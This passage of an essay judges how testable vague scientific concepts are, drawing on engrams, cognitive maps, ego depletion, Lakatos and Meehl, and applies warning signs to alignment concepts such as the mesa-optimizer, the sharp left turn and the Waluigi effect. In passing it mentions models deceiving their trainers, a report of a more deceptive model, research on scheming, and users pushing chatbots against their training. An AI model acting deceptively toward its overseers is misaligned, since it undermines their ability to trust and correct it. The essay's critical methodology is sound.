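Semon was less cautious about heredity. He believed that parents' experiences leave weak engrams in their eggs and sperm, so that memory and inheritance are the same process. Schacter and colleagues call this a key scientific error. They found only one experiment that directly tested his ideas about human memory, and they advise extreme caution about its results. The experiment concerned a phase of excitation that supposedly continues after a stimulus ends, but Semon had not made clear how long this phase lasts or how to detect it independently.

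The American psychologist Karl Lashley tried to find out where engrams are. According to *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020), he typically trained rats to run a maze, removed pieces of their cortex, the brain's outer layer, and tested whether they remembered the route. The more cortex he removed, the worse they did, but it didn't matter which part he took it from. In 1950 he summed up 33 years of this work. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) recounts his conclusion that memories are spread out within functional areas of the cortex. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes his wry comment that the evidence sometimes seemed to show that "learning just is not possible", though he added that "learning sometimes does occur", according to the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*.

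These results were evidence against a maze memory being stored in one small part of the cortex, but not against engrams in general. Josselyn and Tonegawa suggest that Lashley's rats could have solved the maze in more than one way, so damage to one region might not have stopped them. They also think he may have removed tissue from the wrong part of the brain.

In 1949, Lashley's former student Donald Hebb had proposed a theory that could explain such results. He suggested that when brain cells are active together, their connections strengthen and they form a "cell assembly". Activating some of the cells can then activate the rest, and losing a few weakens the memory without destroying it. If he was right, cells active when an animal learns something should be active again when it remembers it.

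To test whether such cells cause an animal to remember, researchers had to control them individually. Josselyn's group did this in mice that had learned to fear a tone. The researchers had made a small set of cells more likely to take part in the memory, and killing those cells removed the fear, while killing a similar number of other cells did not.

Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) tried the opposite in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, activating a memory with light. They altered mice so that recently active cells in one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, would produce a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the mice's diet prevented this until the researchers withdrew it. Blue light from an implanted fiber then made these cells fire.

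The mice first spent time in box A on five days and hardly froze there, whether the light was on or off. The researchers then withdrew the drug for two days and gave the mice electric shocks in box B, so that cells active there acquired the protein. They then restored the drug and returned the mice to box A, where they had never been shocked. When the light came on, the mice froze, which is a sign of fear.

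| Group | Number of mice | Freezing in box A with the light on |
|---|---|---|
| Shocked in box B, with cells from box B labeled | 12 | About 15% of the time |
| Same procedure, but no shock | 12 | No increase |
| Shocked, but with a protein that doesn't respond to light | 12 | No increase |
| Cells from a harmless third box labeled, then shocked in box B | 5 | No significant increase |
| Shocked, with the drug withdrawn for one day instead of two, so fewer unrelated cells were labeled | 5 | About 25% |
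| Shocked, with cells labeled and lit on both sides of the brain | 6 | About 35% |

The control groups rule out the most obvious alternatives. Light alone didn't frighten the mice, and neither did activating cells linked to a place they had no reason to fear. The effect also grew when the researchers labeled the cells more selectively or activated more of them, as it should if the cells carry the memory. It was still weaker than the roughly 60% freezing that mice typically show when returned to a box where they were shocked.

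Liu and colleagues pointed out that they had shown only that activating these cells is enough to produce the behavior, not that recall requires them. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review of later work, describes an experiment in which suppressing such cells during recall reduced fear.

### Was it Semon's engram?

The experiment supports Semon's central claim that an experience leaves a lasting physical trace, which can later become active again. The claim was controversial in his time, when prominent thinkers such as the philosopher Henri Bergson argued that memories are not physical. Semon would probably have accepted the experiment as a test, and Lashley would have had even more reason to, since it answered the question he spent his career on.

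But Semon didn't propose the more specific idea that Liu and colleagues tested, that a small group of cells carries a particular memory. He thought that almost every cell receives some trace of every strong enough experience, and he rejected the idea that a cell stores only one memory. He compared this to placing phonographs around an opera house, where they all record the same performance but the one next to the cellos records mostly cellos. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* later reported engrams for a single memory in several brain regions. This loosely fits Semon's view, though he also expected engrams in eggs and sperm.

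Semon's work also led less directly to the 2012 experiment than the shared word "engram" suggests. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* reports that Lashley used the word but dismissed Semon's view of memory as a basic property of living matter, and that Hebb's book did not cite Semon. People began to equate Hebb's cell assemblies with Semon's engrams only after psychologists rediscovered Semon in the 1970s. *The Emergent Engram* says that others filled in what was missing because Semon never gave a precise definition. Semon's general claim was vindicated, but his successors supplied the parts that made it testable.

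### The cognitive map

Edward Tolman defined a rat's hunger by the time since it last ate, but he was less strict in describing what a rat knows. He thought a rat in a maze learns where things are, while many psychologists of his time thought it learns a chain of responses, such as turning left at one corner and right at the next.

In an experiment Edward Tolman published with Charles Honzik in 1930, one group of rats explored a maze for ten days without finding food. After food appeared on the eleventh day, they soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. They had apparently learned the layout without a reward.

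In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths that fanned out. Thirty-six percent of the rats chose a path that led almost directly to where the food had been, compared with about 6% expected by chance. A rat that had learned only a chain of responses might be expected to take a path next to the old one. But a lamp had been shining near the food, so the rats could have headed for the light. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* criticizes psychology textbooks for leaving out the follow-up studies, so that students take the result as final even though later evidence was complicated.

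Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in his 1948 paper *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*, where he wrote that "something like a field map of the environment gets established in the rat's brain". He also suggested that narrow maps might help explain human problems such as hostility towards outsiders, though the maze experiments provided no evidence for this.

Edwin Guthrie, a rival theorist, had already complained in 1935 that Tolman's approach left the rat "buried in thought". A theory that specifies what a rat knows, but not how that knowledge makes it move, can't predict what the rat will do. Tolman could test the idea of a mental map in particular mazes by assuming that a hungry rat would take the shortest route to food, but if the rat took another route, that could mean either that it had no map or that it wasn't hungry enough.

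Recordings of brain cells provided a different kind of supporting evidence. In 1971, John O'Keefe and his student John Dostrovsky reported on 76 cells in the hippocampus of freely moving rats. Eight of these responded to the rat's location, as *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* also notes. Each of these "place cells" was most active when the rat was in a particular part of its surroundings. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains that such cells can keep firing in the right place after researchers remove some of the landmarks, so they aren't simply responding to one nearby sight or smell.

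O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in a 1978 book that the hippocampus was Tolman's cognitive map. They also added to his claim. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, they said that the map follows Euclidean geometry, represents places independently of where the animal is, and depends on an innate framework that organizes the animal's experience. An animal could have place cells even if some of these additions were false.

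Place cells are good evidence that a rat's brain tracks where the rat is. They don't by themselves show that the rat can use this information to plan a shortcut, which is closer to what Tolman was trying to explain. *Navigation outside of the box* defines the modern test as whether an animal can reach a goal by a new route, and says that researchers in several fields share the concept but haven't agreed on its precise nature. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* calls Tolman's comparison with a field map unfortunate because it suggested a flat sheet in the brain, which many researchers found implausible. "Map" now means a pattern of brain activity that corresponds to the world closely enough for the animal to work out facts such as the shortest way home.

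Delmore's *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (2025) argues that reading the 1948 paper as an early example of the cognitive psychology that followed badly distorts it. If so, O'Keefe and Nadel vindicated an idea that Tolman inspired but might not fully have recognized. Tolman's claim that rats learn more about space than a chain of responses has held up well. Almost 80 years later, researchers still haven't settled whether rats have a single map or how map-like their knowledge of space is.

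### Ego depletion

Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term "ego depletion" in 1998. They proposed that all acts of self-control draw on one limited resource, so resisting a temptation leaves a person less able to do another task that takes willpower, even an unrelated one.

In their best-known experiment, 67 students came to a laboratory that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. Some were allowed to eat the cookies, while others had to eat radishes and leave the cookies alone. A third group got no food. All the students then worked on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes on average, the cookie eaters after 19, and the third group after 21.

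Other psychologists could easily adapt this design by having one group do a task that required self-control and another do an easier version, then comparing how both did on a second task. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their 2010 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, had found a medium-sized effect. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* reports that the analysis covered 198 tests from 83 studies. On average, the groups differed by 0.62 standard deviations (*d* = 0.62).

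Many studies can appear to show an effect that doesn't exist if researchers and journals publish mainly the successes. With 20 people in each group, a difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations to count as statistically significant by the usual standard. With 100 people in each group, 0.28 is enough. If only significant results were published, every published study with 20 people per group would report an effect of at least 0.64, even if the true effect were zero. One sign of this bias is that small studies report larger effects than big ones.

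Evan Carter and Michael McCullough found that pattern in the 2010 data, and after they corrected for it, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. *Cognitive Reserve?* reports that one method of correction slightly reversed the effect, as if using self-control improved it. That seems unlikely, so the correction may have gone too far, but the original figure was clearly unreliable. A later analysis that used stricter rules and included unpublished studies found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardized test. According to the theory, any use of self-control should affect any other, so this result counts against it even if that one effect is real.

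Large replications can avoid publication bias, because researchers commit in advance to a method and to publishing the result. Hagger and Chatzisarantis led one on ego depletion in 2016, although their own meta-analysis had supported the theory.

| Evidence | Size | Average effect (*d*) | Chance that a "depleted" person does worse than someone from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis, 2010 | 198 tests | 0.62 | 67% |
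| Replication, 2016 | 23 laboratories, 2,141 people | 0.04 | 51% |
| Replication, 2021 | 36 laboratories, 3,531 people | 0.06 | 52% |

The last column compares two people picked at random, and its calculation is based on normally distributed scores in both groups. With no effect, the value would be 50%.

### Had anyone been depleted?

Defenders objected that the 2016 experiment might not have used up anyone's self-control. Participants did an easy or hard task that involved spotting the letter "e", then a test of how quickly and consistently they could respond to confusing stimuli (Drummond and Philipp, 2017, *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*). Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pointed out that the letter task had originally been difficult in three ways: participants first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to resist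 the habit, the text was hard to read, and the rules were complicated. The replication kept only the complicated rules.

This is a reasonable objection, because overriding a habit sounds more like self-control than following a complicated rule does. It also refers to features of the original task, which Dang did not invent to explain the failure. But it can't explain why other tasks failed too. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) found no effect using another of the most popular methods, in which participants have to control their attention while watching a video.

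Kathleen Vohs, who had worked on the theory with Baumeister, led the 2021 replication. Each laboratory used one of two procedures intended to require self-control. In the planned analysis, the data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of about the size the researchers expected. When the researchers included people the plan had excluded, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny, at 0.08. It also seemed larger among people who said they were more tired. A defender of the theory could take this as a hint that the procedures had depleted only some participants, but the researchers had not planned that analysis as a test of the theory.

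Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, concluded that even this study couldn't settle whether ego depletion exists. They describe the resource that is supposed to be depleted as metaphorical, which makes it hard to measure how much of it a person has left. In 2007, some of Baumeister's collaborators suggested that the resource might be blood sugar, but more precise measurements published in 2012 did not show that self-control lowers blood sugar. That left performance on the second task as the main sign of depletion. If researchers also use that performance to decide whether the first task was depleting, a failed replication can never count against the theory.

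Psychologists could have avoided this by doing what Tolman did with hunger and defining depletion as, say, ten minutes of work on a particular task. The definition would have been crude, but people would have had to argue about whether the task really required self-control before they saw the results. Instead, hundreds of studies measured performance precisely without establishing a shared measure of depletion. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, psychologists had many correlations but no agreement on which ones the construct had to have.

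The 2016 and 2021 results show that the standard methods produce a very small effect at most, so the original claim was far too strong. The results don't rule out that self-control can weaken with use.

### When an easy test is a poor guide

Lashley could reasonably have given up on the engram in 1950. A psychologist in 2010 had 198 mostly encouraging tests of ego depletion. Judging the concepts by those results would have led to the wrong conclusion about the engram and too much confidence in ego depletion. The gene was both testable and sound, and entelechy was neither, but the engram and ego depletion show that a concept can have one of these qualities without the other.

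Liu and colleagues could check the cause separately from the effect, which the ego depletion researchers could not do. They could count the labeled cells in brain tissue whether or not a mouse froze. If the cells had been labeled and active but the mice had not frozen, they could not have blamed the failure on the light missing its target. This check mattered more than the number of experiments, and it took researchers more than a century after Semon coined the word "engram" to develop the tools for it.

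Anyone with a chatbot can try to make it behave in the opposite way from how it was trained, so evidence for the Waluigi effect could accumulate as easily as it did for ego depletion. If people mostly share the striking examples, thousands of transcripts could be weaker evidence than one experiment that reports every attempt.

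## Early warning signs that a vivid concept is degenerating

The number of encouraging examples is a poor guide to whether a concept is sound. Imre Lakatos and Paul Meehl suggested looking instead at the predictions people make with it. Lakatos, a philosopher of science, asked whether a theory's supporters keep predicting new facts or only accommodate old ones. Meehl, who had written about constructs with Cronbach, asked what supporters must already have achieved before they can reasonably explain away a failed prediction.

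### New facts and old ones

Lakatos thought that scientists rarely test one theory at a time. They work on a research programme, a series of theories that share a "hard core" of assumptions. When a prediction fails, they keep the core and change something in the "protective belt" around it. For the sharp left turn, the core might be that capabilities generalize further than alignment, and the belt might include how fast this happens and at what level of ability.

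Lakatos had no objection to such changes if they led to new predictions. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is theoretically progressive if a stage of it leads to at least one novel prediction, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A programme is degenerating when its supporters stop predicting anything new or their new predictions keep failing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two of Lakatos's examples. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that two stars would appear a different distance apart during a solar eclipse than at night, which nobody had thought to check before. Marxists, by contrast, predicted that workers would get poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialized country. When living standards rose and the revolution came in Russia, they explained both only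 afterwards.

At first, Lakatos counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it yet. By that rule, Einstein would have got no credit for explaining a shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't account for, because astronomers had known about the shift for decades. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, which gives a theory credit for explaining a known fact if nobody designed the theory to explain it. Even under this looser rule, the Waluigi effect gets no credit for explaining the Bing chatbot's outbursts, since people developed the idea while trying to explain them.

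### Can anyone tell before it is too late?

Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970) contains both Lakatos's account and the standard objection to it, from Paul Feyerabend. Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standards "have practical force only if they are combined with a time limit", because an apparent decline may be the beginning of a much longer advance. But any limit would be arbitrary, since if scientists may wait ten years for a programme to recover, there is no clear reason they may not wait eleven.

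Lakatos's own examples strengthen the objection. The kinetic theory of heat, which eventually explained what thermometers measure, lagged behind a rival approach for decades. It overtook the rival only in 1905, when Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used it to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Lakatos concluded that people should shelter a young programme from powerful rivals for a while. He thought they had enough reason to give up even a degenerating programme only when a rival explained everything it had explained and went on to predict more.

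Lakatos replied to Feyerabend by separating appraisal from advice. A philosopher can judge how a programme is doing without telling anyone to leave it, and its supporters can reasonably stay as long as they admit its failures. Feyerabend thought this conceded his point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a philosopher to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. Its June 2026 revision still describes the dilemma as an open problem.

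Lakatos's reply is more useful than the comparison suggests, because an honest record helps people who have not yet chosen what to work on. Turner wrote a note calling his own power-seeking explanation practically irrelevant to alignment, so newcomers didn't have to find that out for themselves. People also don't have to choose between continuing a programme and ending it, as the dilemma assumes. A funder who cuts a programme from twenty researchers to two leaves room for a comeback and doesn't have to time the decision exactly.

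*Cliometric Metatheory* (Meehl, 1992) offers another answer by treating the principles of good science as guidelines that improve the odds of success but don't guarantee it. Feyerabend's followers liked to cite Prout's hypothesis, a nineteenth-century idea about atomic weights that chemists gave up and physicists later partly revived. Meehl thought such cases were dramatic because they were atypical. One revival refutes the rule "always abandon degenerating programmes", but it doesn't refute the guideline that most of them never recover.

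### Credit before excuses

Meehl's own criterion starts from the fact that every test relies on more than the theory. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), an online summary that quotes at length from Meehl's 1990 paper of the same name, gives his formula:

(*T* + *A*ₜ + *A*ᵢ + *C*ₚ + *C*ₙ) → (if *O*₁, then *O*₂).

*T* is the theory, *A*ₜ the other theories that the test relies on, *A*ᵢ the assumptions about the instruments, *C*ₚ the assumption that nothing else interferes, and *C*ₙ the claim that the experimenters did what they reported. If *O*₁ happens without *O*₂, at least one of the five is wrong, but logic alone can't show which. Someone who looks for a search process in a capable network and doesn't find one could blame the idea of a mesa-optimizer, the theory of how networks store information, the probe, some peculiarity of that network, or a mistake in the experiment.

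Meehl thought it was reasonable to protect a theory only if it had "money in the bank", meaning a record of predictions that came true and would have been "damn strange coincidences" if the theory were false. His example was a theory of the weather. Correctly predicting that it will rain in April gives almost no reason to protect the theory. Correctly predicting which five days will be wet gives a better reason, and correctly predicting how much rain will fall on each of them gives a very strong one.

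A successful prediction supports a theory more when the prediction was risky, meaning it would probably have failed if the theory were false. Suppose a theory has a 10% chance of being true and, if it is, a prediction has a 90% chance of succeeding. If the prediction would have a 50% chance of succeeding even if the theory were false, success raises the theory's probability only to 17%. If that chance is 5% instead, success raises it to 67%.

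A risky prediction can count in a theory's favor even when it narrowly fails. Suppose one theory predicts that a correlation is positive, which covers half the possible range from −1 to 1, and another predicts that it lies between 0.1 and 0.3, which covers a tenth. If the correlation turns out to be 0.4, only the vaguer prediction is correct. Meehl would still take the more precise theory more seriously, because its prediction was riskier and missed by only a twentieth of the range.

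Paul Meehl thought most psychological theories had gained little support from their successful predictions, because everything tends to correlate with everything else. He called this the "crud factor". When he and David Lykken checked every pair among 45 variables in a very large sample, 92% of the relationships were statistically significant. One was between the workshop classes boys preferred at school and the branch of the Lutheran church they belonged to. Given enough data, a theory that predicts only that two things are related will nearly always succeed.

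The same problem affects evidence about chatbots. Nardo cited experiments in which models with more RLHF were more likely to express some worrying preferences. Training probably changes most of a model's preferences a little, so anyone who measures enough of them will find some that got worse, whether or not training a model to have a trait also brings out the opposite trait.

Meehl also argued that when a theory is repaired after a failure, the repair should follow from the theory's central ideas and lead to new predictions that succeed. Sturtevant's double exchanges met these conditions, but an explanation that covers only the one awkward result does not.

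His criterion can be applied sooner than Lakatos's because it relies on a record that already exists. But a new idea has no record, so the criterion would reject it at its first failure. Nor can people rely on the field to settle whether a theory is right. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, complained that theories in the softer parts of psychology are neither refuted nor confirmed but "merely fade away as people lose interest". Alignment researchers could likewise stop mentioning the sharp left turn without having learned whether it was real. Meehl (1990) asked when the evidence on a theory is so muddled that psychologists should abandon it and work on something else.

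### Six signs to look for

A concept that is a year old may have no predictions to score. But people can't make risky predictions with it unless they agree on what it means and say what would count against it, and an outsider can check whether they have. The two criteria, together with the earlier complaints about names, suggest six warning signs:

1. Its meanings multiply.
2. People who use it disagree about which cases it covers.
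3. They list observations that would not refute it, but none that would.
4. The argument for it fails when a plain description replaces the name.
5. Its successes support only a weaker claim.
6. It can't be tested yet, and nobody has said what tool is missing or what that tool should show.

Someone can check whether a term has gained several meanings by collecting definitions from several writers and looking for a case that fits one definition but not another. Listeners can't be expected to do this in their heads. When a commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* hears a loose term, he tries to track both what the speaker probably means and what he would mean by it himself, and he goes back when either reading stops making sense. He says this takes so much working memory that he basically can't do it when he is tired.

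A vague description can hide as much as the name it replaces. Another commenter listed what he would want to know instead of hearing that a process "optimizes" something: what feedback loop raises or lowers the quantity, what the loop's steps are, when it operates, whether it has the same effect every time, and what else it changes. If nobody can answer these questions about a trained network, the argument depends on the word "optimizes".

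A critic can write down the weakest claim that would explain each of a concept's successes. If a network plans how to push boxes, for example, the weakest claim is that some trained networks plan, and any stronger claim needs separate evidence.

### Measuring disagreement about cases

Disagreement about cases is the easiest of the six to measure. Two people who use a concept sort the same cases separately, and someone counts how often they agree. Some agreement will happen by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

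κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance.

Suppose two alignment researchers read descriptions of 20 systems and decide which are mesa-optimizers. Each says yes to 10.

| | Second researcher says yes | Second researcher says no |
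|---|---|---|
| First researcher says yes | 6 | 4 |
| First researcher says no | 4 | 6 |

The two raters agree on 12 of the 20 cases, or 60%. Two people who each said yes to half the cases at random would agree on 50% on average (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). Kappa is therefore (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance matters even more when nearly every case gets the same answer. If each researcher said yes to 18 of the 20 cases but they chose different exceptions, they would agree on 16, or 80%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa would be about −0.1.

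Twenty cases are too few for a firm conclusion. In the first example, the margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. With 200 cases and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.1 to 0.3, which would count against the concept. The raters also need full descriptions, including the code where possible, so that they don't disagree merely because facts are missing.

High agreement on when a concept applies isn't enough to make it useful. Two people with the same list of birthdays will agree perfectly on who is a Gemini, but that won't help them predict anyone's character.

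### The AI concepts a year on, and now

The table applies the warning signs to the three AI concepts, first using what people knew a year after each concept appeared and then using what they know in October 2026. "Yes" means the sign is present.

| Warning sign | Mesa-optimizer, 2020 | Now | Sharp left turn, 2023 | Now | Waluigi effect, 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings multiply | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
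| Users disagree on cases | Too early | Yes | No cases | No cases | Yes | Yes |
| No refuting observation stated | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Argument fails without the name | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Successes support a weaker claim | No successes | Yes | No successes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No missing tool named | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |

In 2020, the concept of a mesa-optimizer showed none of these signs. It had one main definition, which excluded networks without internal search, and researchers needed a way to read a network's algorithm to test for it. The argument about mesa-optimizers openly assumed internal search instead of inferring it from good performance. But nobody could inspect a large network well enough to claim that it contained a mesa-optimizer, so there was little to disagree about.

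The mesa-optimizer shows more warning signs now than it did at first, even though the evidence has improved. This is partly because researchers have found possible examples. They apply the term both to a network that fits a rule to numbers and to one that pushes boxes, and neither supports the fear that a model will deceive its trainers. Other writers have also shortened the argument until it depends on the name. A concept may show few warning signs in its first year only because nobody has tried to use it.

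The sharp left turn showed warning signs early. A reader had found five possible meanings within six months, and Soares had said more about which results wouldn't change his mind than about which would. Without the name, there are still arguments that capabilities generalize further than alignment, but fewer that this happens suddenly. Two entries have since improved to "partly". Byrnes ties the turn to AI systems that keep learning without human help, which people can look for, and said that it hadn't happened yet. The sympathetic review's account of why alignment would break also implies a tool that identifies a network's goals throughout training. The weaker-claim sign has appeared as well, because OpenAI's report of a more deceptive model supports only the claim that conduct doesn't always improve with capability.

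People disagreed about cases of the Waluigi effect almost immediately, since nobody outside Microsoft could be sure how the Bing chatbot had been trained. Nardo gave up the claim that a switch is inevitable after commenters found a gap in the reasoning, which is why the third row is marked "partly". But a supporter can still dismiss any return to good behavior as a disguise. If "waluigi" is replaced with "the opposite trait", the claim about what training makes easier is unaffected, but the claim that switches are permanent loses its basis, because it depends on the waluigi being a deceitful villain.

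The Waluigi effect gets the two "no" entries for a missing tool because testing its main claim requires no new tool. Those entries are less reassuring than they look, because in more than three years nobody appears to have published the comparison that would test the claim. Supporters' failure to run an easy test may be a worse sign than their inability to run a difficult one. This could be added as a seventh sign, but it would be fitted to the Waluigi effect and would need to be tried on other concepts before anyone relied on it.

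Another person might judge the entries differently, especially the many marked "partly". Two people could fill in the table separately and calculate kappa to measure how well their answers agree. Ideally, the people filling in the earlier columns would have read nothing written later.

### How the signs would have done in the past

A rough way to test the six signs is to imagine that someone had applied them to the historical cases before the outcomes were known, and had advised dropping any concept that showed three or more.

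| Concept and date | Signs present | Advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene, 1913 | None | Keep | Vindicated |
| Entelechy, 1913 | No refuting observation; fails without the name; success of a weaker claim; no tool named | Drop | Abandoned |
| Organizer, 1936 | No refuting observation for its chemical; no tool named | Keep | Vindicated |
| Cognitive map, 1948 | No refuting observation; success of a weaker claim; no tool named | Drop | Main claim supported, details disputed |
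| Engram, 1950 | Several meanings; no refuting observation; success of a weaker claim; no tool named | Drop | General claim vindicated |
| Ego depletion, 2010 | None obvious | Keep | Very small effect at most |

The engram is the most serious false alarm. In 1950, Semon's followers could have used the word for a trace in any living tissue, Lashley used it for a trace in the brain, and Hebb had just proposed assemblies of cells. When a rat remembered a maze after losing part of its cortex, one could always suppose that the memory was stored elsewhere. Lashley's results supported only the weaker claim that remembering a maze depends on having enough cortex, and he had no prospect of switching chosen cells on and off. A defender could have replied that Hebb's theory implied something that better instruments might detect, which would have removed one warning sign but left the other three.

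Ego depletion illustrates the opposite mistake, in which a degenerating concept looks healthy. Psychologists had a definition, a standard experiment, clear predictions and a proposed measure, blood sugar. Their disagreement about which tasks use up self-control became obvious only after the 2016 replication failed. Someone could have exposed it in 2010 by asking psychologists to sort 20 tasks into those that deplete people and those that don't. Low agreement between them, measured by kappa, would have been a useful warning, but nobody could have calculated it from the published papers.

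If the cognitive map counts as a success, the advice was right for the gene, entelechy and the organizer, and wrong for the other three. Kappa can measure this agreement too, with the signs as one rater and history as the other. The signs predicted failure for three of the six concepts, and two of the six failed. At those rates, the two raters would agree on half the cases by chance, and they did agree on half, so kappa is 0.

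Keeping only the signs that worked would be risky, because with six signs to choose from, at least one was likely to look good by chance. One sign was that the argument failed without the concept's name. Among these six concepts, that was true only of entelechy, which biologists abandoned. But two of the six turned out badly, so a sign that picked out one concept at random would have had a one in three chance of doing as well.

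Lakatos's and Meehl's criteria don't do much better on the two hardest cases, ego depletion and the engram. By Lakatos's criterion, ego depletion looked progressive in 2010, because psychologists kept predicting the effect in new tasks and reporting that they had found it. Meehl's rule would have given more reason for suspicion, since those studies mostly predicted only that depleted people would do worse, not by how much. But his rule would also have counted against the engram, which had very few successful predictions behind it after Lashley's 33 years of work.

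### What the famous cases leave out

Six cases is a small sample, and people remember these six because of how they ended. Historians write about Spemann's organizer and Driesch's entelechy, but rarely about a term that a dozen biologists used for five years and then forgot. The cases therefore can't show what share of vague concepts turn out to be sound, and the value of a warning sign depends heavily on that share.

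A hypothetical set of warning signs might flag 80% of unsound concepts and 40% of sound ones. If 10 of every 100 concepts are sound, the signs flag 72 unsound concepts and 4 sound ones, so a flagged concept has about a 5% chance of being sound. If 50 of every 100 are sound, the signs flag 40 unsound concepts and 20 sound ones, and that chance rises to about 33%. Nobody knows which proportion of sound concepts is closer to the truth for alignment research.

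Meehl saw the same weakness in the philosophy of science. Philosophers defended their accounts of good method with favorite episodes from the history of science, and their opponents answered with different ones. In *Cliometric Metatheory*, he predicted that this would lead to endless disagreement, and wrote that the field looked much like a degenerating research programme. He wanted researchers to draw episodes at random and test statistically which features of a theory correlate with success. *Why Paul Meehl will revolutionize the philosophy of science* (2005) presents this as a way to settle long-standing questions in the field and help scientists choose better methods.

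Keeping an empty concept wastes researchers' time, while dropping a sound one can delay a discovery or leave a danger unexamined. If a flagged concept has a 5% chance of being sound, and success would be worth 50 times the effort, the expected return is 2.5 times the effort, so the work is worth doing. If success would be worth only 10 times the effort, the expected return is half the effort, so the work isn't worth doing.

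Alignment researchers can easily imagine very large benefits from their work, since the dangers they study include human extinction. The same reasoning would justify years of work on any catastrophe that someone can describe vividly, so it makes sense to do the quick checks first. Asking two people to sort 20 cases takes an afternoon, and a poor result can lead researchers to improve the definition rather than abandon the concept.

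### A forward test

To test whether the signs predict degeneration, researchers would have to score concepts before anyone knows how they turn out. They could list every new term from the main alignment forums in a given year that at least ten other people later used, then draw 60 at random. Two raters would score each term on the six signs and publish the scores. They would also ask people who use each term which measurement they would accept as confirming it and which as refuting it.

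Five or ten years later, a different group would decide which concepts had been confirmed, without seeing the scores. If 15 of 30 unflagged concepts had been confirmed but only 6 of 30 flagged ones, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 20. The researchers should also check whether the signs predict confirmation better than a simpler measure, such as the number of people who used the term in its first year. Some concepts would remain undecided, and the researchers would have to specify in advance how to count them.

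People who don't want to wait could run a version of the test on old concepts. They could draw terms at random from the indexes of old biology and psychology journals, give raters only what scientists wrote about each term in its first few years, and replace the term with a code such as McDermott's G0034 to keep raters from recognizing it. Raters who guessed the concept anyway would have to drop out.

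Recent work on the quality of AI safety concepts has been narrower. Summerfield and colleagues criticized research on "scheming" but did not measure whether people agree on which cases count as scheming. The 2026 paper *Trilemma* comes closer to a forward test by checking whether attributing a goal to an AI agent helps an observer predict what the agent does next. Researchers could use the same approach to check whether the label "mesa-optimizer" helps predict a network's behavior.
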